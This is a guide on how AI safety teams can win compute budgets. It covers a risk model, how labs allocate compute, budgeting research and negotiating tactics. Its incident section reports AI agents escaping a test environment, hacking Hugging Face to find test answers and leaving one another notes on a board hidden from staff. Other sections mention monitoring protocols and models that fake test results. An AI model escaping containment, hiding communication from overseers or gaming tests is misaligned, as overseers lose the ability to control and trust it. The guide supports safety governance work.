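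½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

times its usual rate. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month a company spends at a dangerous level of capability. The rest comes with each increase in capability, regardless of its speed. Gan adds both kinds over the takeoff period into a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. In the main case, that probability is 75% without regulation, so *H* is about 1.39.

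A regulator then divides up the compute to minimize this probability, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the company. Gan also caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of the service is also proportional to the square root of customers' share of the compute, so customers whose share falls from 45% to *i* lose 1 − √(*i* / 45%) of it. A loss of 11.5% leaves them with about 35.2% of the compute and raises safety's share to 14.8%.

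The regulator could take the chips from capability research instead. Each chip would then reduce the hazard by 25% more, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches the most dangerous capability levels. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees up its chips.

How much service that wait sacrifices depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, their share would jump to 95%, and delay would sacrifice a lot of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove 0.084 of hazard for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers could use none of the freed chips, the figure for research would rise to 0.111, making research the better source. The two sources are equally good when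 customers would end up with 63.5% of the compute. Above that share, compute for the extra safety work should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

Giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute, taken from customers' share, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Gan's headline figure of 51% also depends on when safety gets the compute. In that plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps until it is back at 5% halfway up the capability scale. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects against more of the risk ahead, and customers lose less by giving up chips while the models are still weak. A simpler schedule, with about 26% for safety over the first three-tenths of the scale and 5% afterwards, still lowers the probability to 52.1%.

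If the starting probability is 25%, the best customer-funded plan reduces it to 14%. This result doesn't independently support the first, because the plan cuts *H* by just under half in both cases. That cut lowers the probability by 24 percentage points from the higher start and 11 from the lower one.

### Which assumptions matter

The size of the reduction depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". It supposed that AI would have a 75% chance of taking over in a full-speed takeoff, and that strict risk assessments could lower this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model's most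 important number therefore comes from an illustrative guess about a different policy, which Gan partly acknowledges by calling it a modelling choice.

The answer depends heavily on the guess. If a pause would have lowered the probability only to 50%, the best customer-funded plan reaches 58% instead of 51%. If the underlying dangers stay the same but safety research is a quarter as productive, a constant share of 14.5% lowers the probability from 97.9% to 96.8%, which hardly seems worth two months of customer service.

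The main case also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that is still under control then helps to align its successors. If the danger continues at full strength, the same constant share leaves the probability above 99%, so even a large safety budget during takeoff achieves very little.

The advice to spend early conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when more capable AIs can help with alignment. They disagree because Gan's main case keeps the productivity of safety research constant while capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. Gan calculates that the advice could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. A reversal is quite possible if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. The case for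 spending early is also weaker if safety research depends on the number of chips it has rather than its share of them. This seems closer to how the work goes in practice, since an alignment experiment needs a certain number of GPU-hours regardless of the company's total.

Where the compute should come from depends on other assumptions. In the table, a higher break-even share makes it more likely that capability research should give up compute. If the share is above 95%, capability research should give up compute no matter how many chips customers could use, because safety research keeps the remaining 5%.

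| Assumption | Break-even customer share after takeoff |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research pace is proportional to its compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Value of service follows a fourth root | 239.9% |
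| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service | 106.5% |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

The length of the takeoff period and the starting probability barely matter. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 75% should agree about who pays if they accept the rest of the model. The value that customers get from extra compute matters far more, and Gan chose a square-root function for it without estimating it from data.

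Capability research's starting share of compute is easier to check. Gan finds that extra safety compute should come from capability research in every case once that research uses more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that such a company should slow capability research to free compute for safety. But "everything else" includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so research itself may have been below 64%. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%, already below that threshold, so the conclusion could change from one year to the next and is a weak basis for a permanent rule.

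The model also doesn't determine how much safety work is enough. Gan chose the 11.5% limit on lost service, which determines safety's share. If customers may lose 34.5% of their service, a constant safety share can rise to about 31%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 41%. If they may lose 69.1%, the probability falls to 31%. Each further loss of service reduces the probability by less. The model leaves out staff. The plan that reaches 51% gives safety researchers more than a third of the company's chips in the first month, and a real team would first have to find people who could use them.

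### Using one figure to check the other

The research division with a million GPU-hours can compare its task list with a share of compute set by management. The tasks add up to 142,800 GPU-hours, or about 14% of the division's compute, while a third would be about 333,000. If each safety researcher uses about 3,000 hours a quarter, the team would need about 63 more researchers to use the extra 190,000 hours. A team that can't hire them should not ask for a third this quarter, though it could ask for the positions. If management offers only 10%, the team can use the list to show what work the missing 42,800 hours would have supported, and management then has to decide which tasks to drop.

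The division can also use the list to write a rule for later quarters. Monitoring can stay at 20% of the inference that the team has to watch. The other tasks took 82,800 hours, or 8.3% of the division's compute, and the team can ask to keep that share. Suppose the division doubles to two million hours next year, and the inference that needs monitoring triples to 900,000. Under this rule, the team would get 180,000 hours for monitoring and about 166,000 for everything else. The original 142,800 hours would not have covered the monitoring alone.

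## Finding out who decides and when

At a large AI developer, the research division's request for 142,800 GPU-hours in the last example may need approval from more than one person. Executives decide how much compute to buy and how to split it between customers and research. Research leaders then divide their share among projects, and someone also has to handle requests that come up between allocation rounds. If a safety team asks a research director for chips that the company has already promised to customers, the director will refuse, however good the team's case is.

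### How OpenAI divides its compute

When OpenAI's new image generator went viral in March 2025, the company took "a bunch of compute" from research to serve users, according to Brockman's account in Gizmodo. So the people who lead research at OpenAI don't fully control how much compute they have to allocate.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divide that total. In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said they review the company's research every one to two months. They go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They allocate compute according to the ranking, partly to show the research staff, then about 500 people, what the priorities are. Chen said people get very creative about making backroom deals for GPUs, and that the hardest decisions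 involve projects OpenAI can't fund right now.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes a slower cycle, in which OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and researchers whose needs changed between meetings could ask for "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, that its flex requests had been denied. But other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make those decisions. A team that made its case only to McGrew would have missed some of the people it had to persuade.

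The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI sets budgets quarterly and revises the ranking more often. OpenAI may also have changed its process between 2024 and 2025. There seems to be no public information on whether flex requests still exist. In early 2026, researchers were applying to top executives for credits, and those applications could be flex requests under another name.

Even senior staff can be refused resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted more compute and staff to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times, in the article carried by The Irish Times, that leadership rejected these requests and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture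 was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. A safety team faces the same kind of judgement, because the people ranking its project have to believe both that the problem matters and that the method could work.

### Where OpenAI's safety teams report

The reporting lines changed twice in 2026. In March, chief executive Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, The Information reported. In July, Chen told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

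That puts the head of safety systems two steps below one of the two people who rank research projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Chen wanted the change to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, while critics said that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. The short route to Chen helps a budget request if Chen is sympathetic. If not, the next appeal presumably goes to Altman, who stopped overseeing safety directly in March. The July memo, as reported, concerned only the safety teams, so anyone seeking a security budget would need to check that reporting line separately.

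Outsiders also can't be sure who handles requests about particular dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, but a spokesperson denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Jain. A request for compute to test biological risks therefore probably goes first to the biology lead and then to Jain.

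The people in these jobs change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures from safety, alignment and ethics roles, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI had already moved Aleksander Mądry, an earlier head of the Preparedness team, to other work in 2024, and *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the next head, Candela, left the team too. A safety team can lose its budget through this kind of turnover without anyone deciding to cut it. Kahn's sources said that when Ilya Sutskever left, Superalignment lost the only member with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute. One source thought the team's trouble getting compute had started well before Sutskever fell out with Altman, so losing him probably wasn't the only cause.

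Deciding whether to release a model is a separate process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. The group's advice can strengthen a request for more testing.

### Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that he spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute individual projects and teams are using. The cloud business and internal teams submit plans in advance. Pichai called anything Google has committed to a customer "sacrosanct", so internal teams have to share what is left.

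Researchers at Google used to have more freedom. At Google Brain, then one of the company's two AI labs, each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips rose and fell with demand, according to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (The Star, 2026). Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. It still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but the pool is tighter when the company is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that one such training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work.

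Another former researcher, Anna Goldie, described having to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". But when Goldie was about to leave to start a company, Google offered more compute as a reason to stay. A credible plan to leave can evidently prompt a budget decision outside the normal rounds, though a team can't use that tactic often.

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. The announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, puts Kavukcuoglu in charge of model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and doesn't mention where safety teams report. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argued that the cloud business now had priority over Gemini for compute. That is an analyst's interpretation of a management change, but if it's right, Google DeepMind's safety researchers are competing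 for a share of less compute.

At Anthropic's allocation meetings, each team explains what it would do with the compute, and the group then openly discusses the return on it, according to Rao, the finance chief, in the interview transcribed by Sozai. Rao describes these talks as collaborative and spends 30–40% of his time on compute. A safety team at such a meeting has to explain what "return" means for work that brings in no revenue. There seems to be no public account of who settles disagreements there or who speaks for safety research. By contrast, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve releases.

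On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood told investors how the company prioritizes new GPUs, according to Microsoft's transcript. They go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research and development, and the rest go to Azure, its cloud business. Hood also said customers had already contracted to use many of the GPUs for most of their useful life, so this order probably applies only to chips Microsoft hasn't yet promised to anyone. Safety research would presumably come under research and development, but Hood didn't mention it.

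Meta has moved these decisions closer to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In January 2026, he announced Meta Compute, an infrastructure group that reports directly to him and not to Alexandr Wang, who was hired to build "personal superintelligence", according to Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push* (2026). Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross lead the group, according to The Mainstream (2026). Meta also asked its technology chief to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to fund Wang's team, according to Slashdot's summary of a New York Times report, though Meta disputes this. A former insider quoted in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* said some new recruits were frustrated at having to compete for computing power that Meta had promised them. Meta replied that it believed Wang's lab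 had more compute per researcher than any other in the industry. Who sets the compute budget for Meta's safety teams doesn't appear to be public.

The order of priority matters most when compute runs short. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 units. It promises 500 to customers and 300 to a flagship training run, which leaves 200 for all other research, including 20 for safety. Then a data centre opens late and 100 units don't arrive. If the company protects its customers and the training run, other research drops from 200 units to 100. If every team in that group takes the same percentage cut, safety drops from 20 to 10. The safety team loses 50% of its compute because the company is 10% short, even though nobody changed their mind about the value of safety work.

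### What research on budgeting has found

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1964 that the best guide to a government agency's budget was its budget the year before. Officials usually accepted most of what an agency did as a base and argued about the increase. Much the same may happen when two executives rank 300 projects every month or two, since they can't rethink each one from scratch. If so, getting safety work into the base is worth more than winning a single large grant for it.

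In a 1974 study of 29 departments at the University of Illinois, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik tested whether a department's power affects its budget. They measured power by department heads' ratings and by seats on important university committees. More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after the researchers controlled for teaching load, national ranking and number of faculty. Their budgets also depended less on how many students wanted their courses.

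In a second paper on the same departments, Salancik and Pfeffer found that a department's ability to bring in outside grants and contracts best predicted its power. Power affected the allocation of graduate fellowships most, because they were the scarcest and most critical resource. Power made no difference to the allocation of summer faculty fellowships, which were the least scarce.

These are correlations from one university. Department heads might have rated a department as powerful because they knew it had a large budget. Committee seats are a better measure of power, but departments with large budgets may also get seats more easily. Still, a safety team should expect power to matter a lot for compute, which is among the scarcest resources an AI company has. The team should also want a seat in the allocation meeting, if only to hear which arguments succeed.

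The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term "influence costs" for the harm this competition does, which includes the time employees spend trying to sway decisions, the bad decisions that result, and the drawbacks of rules meant to prevent both. A manager who listens to everyone learns more, but also gives everyone a reason to lobby. Milgrom and Roberts therefore argued that a company can sometimes do better by limiting access to the decision-maker or following a fixed rule, even if the rule leaves out useful information. In a later paper with Margaret Meyer, they argued that influence costs are especially high in units with poor prospects, because people there are trying to keep their jobs.

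A simple contest model, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how large the costs can get. Suppose *n* equal teams compete for compute worth *V*, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort. A team that spends *x*, while the others spend *Y* altogether, expects a net gain of

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

This is highest when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)<sup>2</sup> = 1. Since the teams are equal, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each team's effort is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*<sup>2</sup>. If five teams compete for 10,000 GPU-hours, each puts in effort it values at 1,600 GPU-hours, for a total of 8,000.

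If 80% of the compute renewed automatically, the teams would compete for only 2,000 hours and spend the equivalent of 1,600 on lobbying, but a project that no longer deserves its chips might keep them. Real teams probably lobby less than the model predicts, since they also have to do their research. Still, the model helps explain why a manager might welcome a rule such as "monitoring gets 20% of the inference it watches", which removes one argument from every round.

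A security chief's job is closer to a safety lead's, because both ask for money to prevent things that may never happen. Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed 40 security executives and managers for a study published in 2016. To decide what to fund first, the interviewees mostly used frameworks, which are published lists of recommended protections. Few relied on calculations of financial return. Most said senior management supported them, and some found it harder to hire skilled people than to get money.

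Joseph Da Silva and Rikke Bjerg Jensen interviewed 15 security chiefs and six other senior leaders in 2019 and 2020. Leaders often couldn't judge the threats themselves and relied on the security chief to interpret them, a role Da Silva and Jensen compare to a soothsayer's. This gave the chiefs influence but made their position precarious, and some presented risks in ways that served themselves. Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own work, and neither tested which arguments raise a budget.

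Not all of this carries over to AI companies. A university department can keep the same name, staff and rivals for decades, while OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times in three years. Power in an AI company probably belongs more to individuals than to departments, and a map of it goes out of date sooner. A safety lead also can't count on the deference that security chiefs get, because people such as Chen and Pachocki are AI researchers and will argue about the method. AI safety has fewer established frameworks to cite than computer security. The nearest substitute is the company's own frontier safety policy, so a test the policy requires should be easier to fund than one a researcher merely recommends.

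### Drawing up a decision map

An organisation chart is a poor place to start, because it doesn't record who was in the room. It's better to find three or four recent requests of a similar size, including at least one that failed, and ask the people who made them what happened. A safety team can then fill in the map in this order:

1. Write down who can approve each part of the request. Compute, engineers and testing time may need three different people.
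2. Write down who can block it, including people with no formal veto. The engineers who schedule jobs, the security staff who control access to model weights, and the manager of a borrowed engineer can all stop a project.
3. Get the date of each round and the earlier date by which the decision-makers form their views. At a company with a monthly ranking and a quarterly budget, the last ranking before the budget meeting may settle most of it.
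4. Find out what happens if nobody makes a new decision. The allocation might continue at the same number of hours, continue as a share, or end.
5. Ask what can take the chips back after approval, such as a large training run or a sudden rise in customer demand.

For the research division's request, with a quarter that starts on 1 April, the result might look like this:

| Request | Who approves | Who can block | Date | Next quarter |
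|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 60,000 hours | Research chief | Head of infrastructure | Budget meeting, 10 March | Renews at 20% of monitored inference |
| Tests of new models, 12,000 hours | Research chief | Manager of the release schedule | When each model gets a release date | New decision for each model |
| Alignment experiments, 60,000 hours | Research chief | Owner of the main training run | Project ranking, 20 February | New ranking, starting from this quarter's hours |
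| Reruns, 10,800 hours | Head of research operations | Engineers who schedule jobs | Any time | Ends on 30 June |
| Two borrowed engineers | Their current manager | The same manager | Before the manager's next project plan | Ends on the agreed date |

In this example, the team has to make its case for alignment experiments by 20 February, almost three weeks before the budget meeting. It also has to persuade a manager who controls no compute, because the tests need engineers to run them. The monitoring needs the most care this quarter, since it will renew by rule and the team may not have to argue for it again.

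Needs that come up at random between rounds wait half a round on average, about six and a half weeks with quarterly budgets and two to four weeks with a ranking every month or two. In the July memo, Chen told OpenAI's staff that release cycles had become much shorter. If a team has three weeks to test a model and finds something alarming on the second day, the next quarterly meeting will come too late. The team should agree in advance on who can grant extra hours that week, how many, and who takes over if that person is away.

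## Winning agreement from product and research teams

Once a safety team knows who decides and when, it has to persuade people who would rather use the chips for something else. The most detailed record of such an effort comes from OpenAI in 2026, where executives turned down a request for closer monitoring and the company made such monitoring compulsory a few months later.

### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

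Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

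On 11 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI had loosened the models' guardrails to measure how well they could hack. Fortune (2026) reported that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and sought the answers to their test. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had left one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Closer monitoring might well have found that board.

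On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran programs for its training runs, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. On 7 August, early test results suggested Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research systems. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, with no date given for resuming it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continued.

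Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The delays to research probably cost much more, though OpenAI hasn't given a figure.

Altman said in an August interview, quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. At the end of September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training toward safety, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

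Monitoring could account for all of that increase, so it may not be a large gain for safety researchers. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring a quarter of a company's compute takes 5% of the total, and monitoring half takes 10%. Altman's remark suggests that alignment research got some of the chips, but doesn't indicate how many. Chen's figure is also a change from a starting point that OpenAI hasn't published, so it can't be compared with the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic's safety work used in July.

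OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after restricting it. Later that month the company reported that agents had again reached the public internet without permission, and it paused training of its latest models a second time. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

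It's hard to say how much of this the breach caused. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Most likely, the breach led to the July pause and the Astra results added to what came afterwards. Since the breach and the Astra results came less than a month apart, nobody can tell how much compute safety work would have gained from the breach alone.

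### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how the company allocated its GPUs for reinforcement learning after it restricted Astra. In the week after 7 August, the number of these GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If Astra-class models had *A* GPUs before the restriction and other models had *B*, then

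0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Of every 1,000 GPUs in these workloads, Astra-class models had about 255 and lost 151. Other models gained 128. The total fell by 23, or a little over 2%.

A safety team could show worried colleagues these figures as evidence that restricting one dangerous model does little harm to everyone else. Most researchers kept their chips, and some got more. OpenAI says the data match anecdotal reports of researchers moving compute they could no longer use on restricted work to other projects.

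The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reaches the less comfortable conclusion that the compute "moved rather than stopped". If a restriction barely changes total research compute at a company that wanted it to work, it may not slow AI progress much.

When OpenAI restricted Astra, the chips went to weaker models. That doesn't matter if the aim was to keep Astra contained while engineers built safer systems, but if the aim was to slow capability research, the restriction achieved much less. It probably still slowed that research a little, because researchers had chosen to use those chips on Astra and presumably thought the other work less valuable, though GPU counts can't show how much less.

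The starting point for the 59.2% is also awkward, because Astra-class work had already fallen after 20 July and most of the Astra compute between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Part of the later fall may therefore be due to safety tests ending. The comparison also covers only one week and one kind of training.

The July shutdown, by contrast, closed a service that many training runs shared, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Researchers couldn't move their work elsewhere until the service came back. To slow capability research as a whole, a team therefore needs a cap on total compute or a restriction on something all the projects use. But a team that only wants to contain one model can ask for much less, and can promise its colleagues that they'll keep their chips.

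A safety team should also ask in advance who will get the chips that a restriction frees. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the extra compute for other models went to safety research. If a safety team had arranged to receive a third of the 151 freed GPUs, it would have gained about 50, and other teams would still have gained 78.

### Tactics and where they fail

The quickest way for a safety team to move up a research ranking is to convince someone who helps draw it up. At OpenAI, Pachocki is one of those people, and he would be a very well-placed sponsor. He signed a July open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and in September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

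But Pachocki published that essay three days after OpenAI released Astra. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that Pachocki also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because the world will need them for defence. A sponsor can agree about the danger and still approve the next training run. Sponsors also leave, and the Superalignment team lost its sponsor when Sutskever did. Their influence may not extend to everything a team requests. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. It's safer to ask a sponsor for a specific number of GPU-hours by a specific date than for general support.

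Another approach is to show that safety work improves the product. This should appeal to OpenAI's executives. The Irish Times reported that the teams behind the company's video and image generators, Sora and DALL-E, felt short of resources because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI made the product argument itself in August, when it wrote in its policy newsletter that building trustworthy models is "essential to delivering better products". The same issue described a system that looks for patterns of serious abuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to customers' data. The system lets the company keep serving customers with strict privacy requirements, so its sales staff have a reason to support the work. The product argument also suits training models not to cheat, since a coding agent that fakes its test results is no use to customers.

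Some of the most important safety work does not benefit the product. A customer won't notice whether researchers checked an unreleased model for signs that it would sabotage its own training. A team that has justified its whole budget by product benefits will struggle to defend that check when chips are scarce. The product argument also favours projects that mix safety with capability research, which may not raise the safety share under a counting rule like Anthropic's.

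A team can also wait until after an incident to ask. OpenAI's executives rejected more monitoring when the danger was hypothetical, but the company adopted it after the danger became public. It did so even though Anthropic, its main rival, saw no need to pause in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

Another company's accident may also help win agreement. A former OpenAI safety employee wrote in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that Anthropic and Meta hadn't noticed their own models' break-ins until OpenAI's became public. A safety team can first make a small request, for a search of the company's own logs, and the findings may justify a larger one.

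The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments "policy windows" and found that the people who benefit usually have their proposals ready beforehand. OpenAI shut down its training service nine days after the break-in, so anyone who began costing a monitoring system that week was already late. A safety team can prepare by keeping a short list of requests, each with its cost and the kind of incident that would justify it.

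Safety budgets approved after an accident tend to address that kind of accident. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, argues that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A hacking incident is a good reason to isolate and monitor models, but it doesn't do much to support a request to test whether they could help make a biological weapon. Some accidents will also do too much harm for a larger budget afterwards to make up for it.

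A release gate lets a safety team make its request before anything has gone wrong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The safety staff didn't have to show that their work should rank above 300 other projects. Afterward, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first.

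OpenAI's monitoring system also includes a small gate that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a flagged activity. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they're expected to pause the activity.

Gates depend on someone deciding that a model has reached the threshold. In July, experts told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face hack might have reached a category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause. The company's leadership can also overrule its safety advisers or rewrite the policy. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the policy. The changes since then have mostly tightened the rules, but a company under more commercial pressure could use the same power to loosen them.

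Finally, staff can put pressure on their employer together. More than 1,300 AI industry employees signed the July letter, which called for an option to manage the pace of frontier AI development worldwide. Signing is much less of a sacrifice than resigning, and a manager who needs those people can't ignore all of them. But mainly governments could deliver that option, so nobody at OpenAI could have met the request by granting a team 50,000 GPU-hours.

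Resignations attract more attention. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes a growing group of employees who have quit in protest and credits one of them, Coxon, with tipping opinion toward a slowdown. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible. When someone like him leaves, the remaining safety staff lose an ally who understands the system and can attend meetings. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers the same week, according to thezvi. Whatever the reasons, the firings probably made some colleagues more careful about what they say.

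In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, which would take chips and engineers. Others wanted training to stop, which would mean leaving chips unused or moving them to other work. With the requests split this way, managers can easily acknowledge the concern and grant neither. Employees would probably get more resources by pressing for one request that most of them support, such as a minimum number of days for testing each finished model.

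None of the evidence clearly isolates the effect of any one of these tactics. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's safety teams had a sponsor, an incident, a gate and worried colleagues all at once. But the earlier refusal suggests that a good technical argument was not enough without them.

### What to give in return

Research and product teams agree more readily to a restriction when they know what they'll keep. OpenAI's pause included several such concessions, which may or may not have been negotiated.

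A pause with a fixed end date is easier to plan around than an indefinite one, and a product manager can still give customers a release date. But fixing the date gives up the right to extend the pause if the checks aren't finished, and it encourages other teams to wait when they could be helping to fix the problem. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set the length in advance. For the September pause, it said training would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. A reasonable compromise is to set a date and name the two or three tests whose failure would extend the pause.

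The safety team can accept a narrower scope. OpenAI emphasised that its August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", which must have reassured most of the company. But a narrow restriction may miss the next problem. The strictest controls applied to Astra, which hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, and customers were already using it.

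OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, had six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). They couldn't examine the agents' earlier attempts to escape the test environment and move across OpenAI's network. A safety team that accepts a limit like this gives up evidence it might need for its next request.

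Compute can go back to other models, as it did after 7 August. This is probably the easiest concession for a team that cares only about containment, but a team that hoped the restriction would gain time for alignment research gives up most of that benefit. It can also add monitoring work, since 128 extra GPUs running other models produce more activity.

The company can pay for safeguards centrally instead of from each team's budget. Because OpenAI isn't passing its monitoring costs on to customers, its sales staff have one less reason to object. But teams that don't pay for monitoring have no reason to design experiments that need less of it. Charging each team for its own monitoring gives it that reason, but also a reason to claim that its work doesn't need monitoring. The company can partly avoid both problems by funding monitoring centrally and publishing how much each team's monitoring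 costs. This also keeps the cost from being hidden in general overheads, where a finance officer looking for savings may cut it without knowing what it paid for.

The safety team can offer to run its checks sooner or in a different order, but it shouldn't offer to lower the standard for passing them. Once it has approved a doubtful model in return for GPU-hours, people have little reason to trust its next approval.

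### A worked bargain

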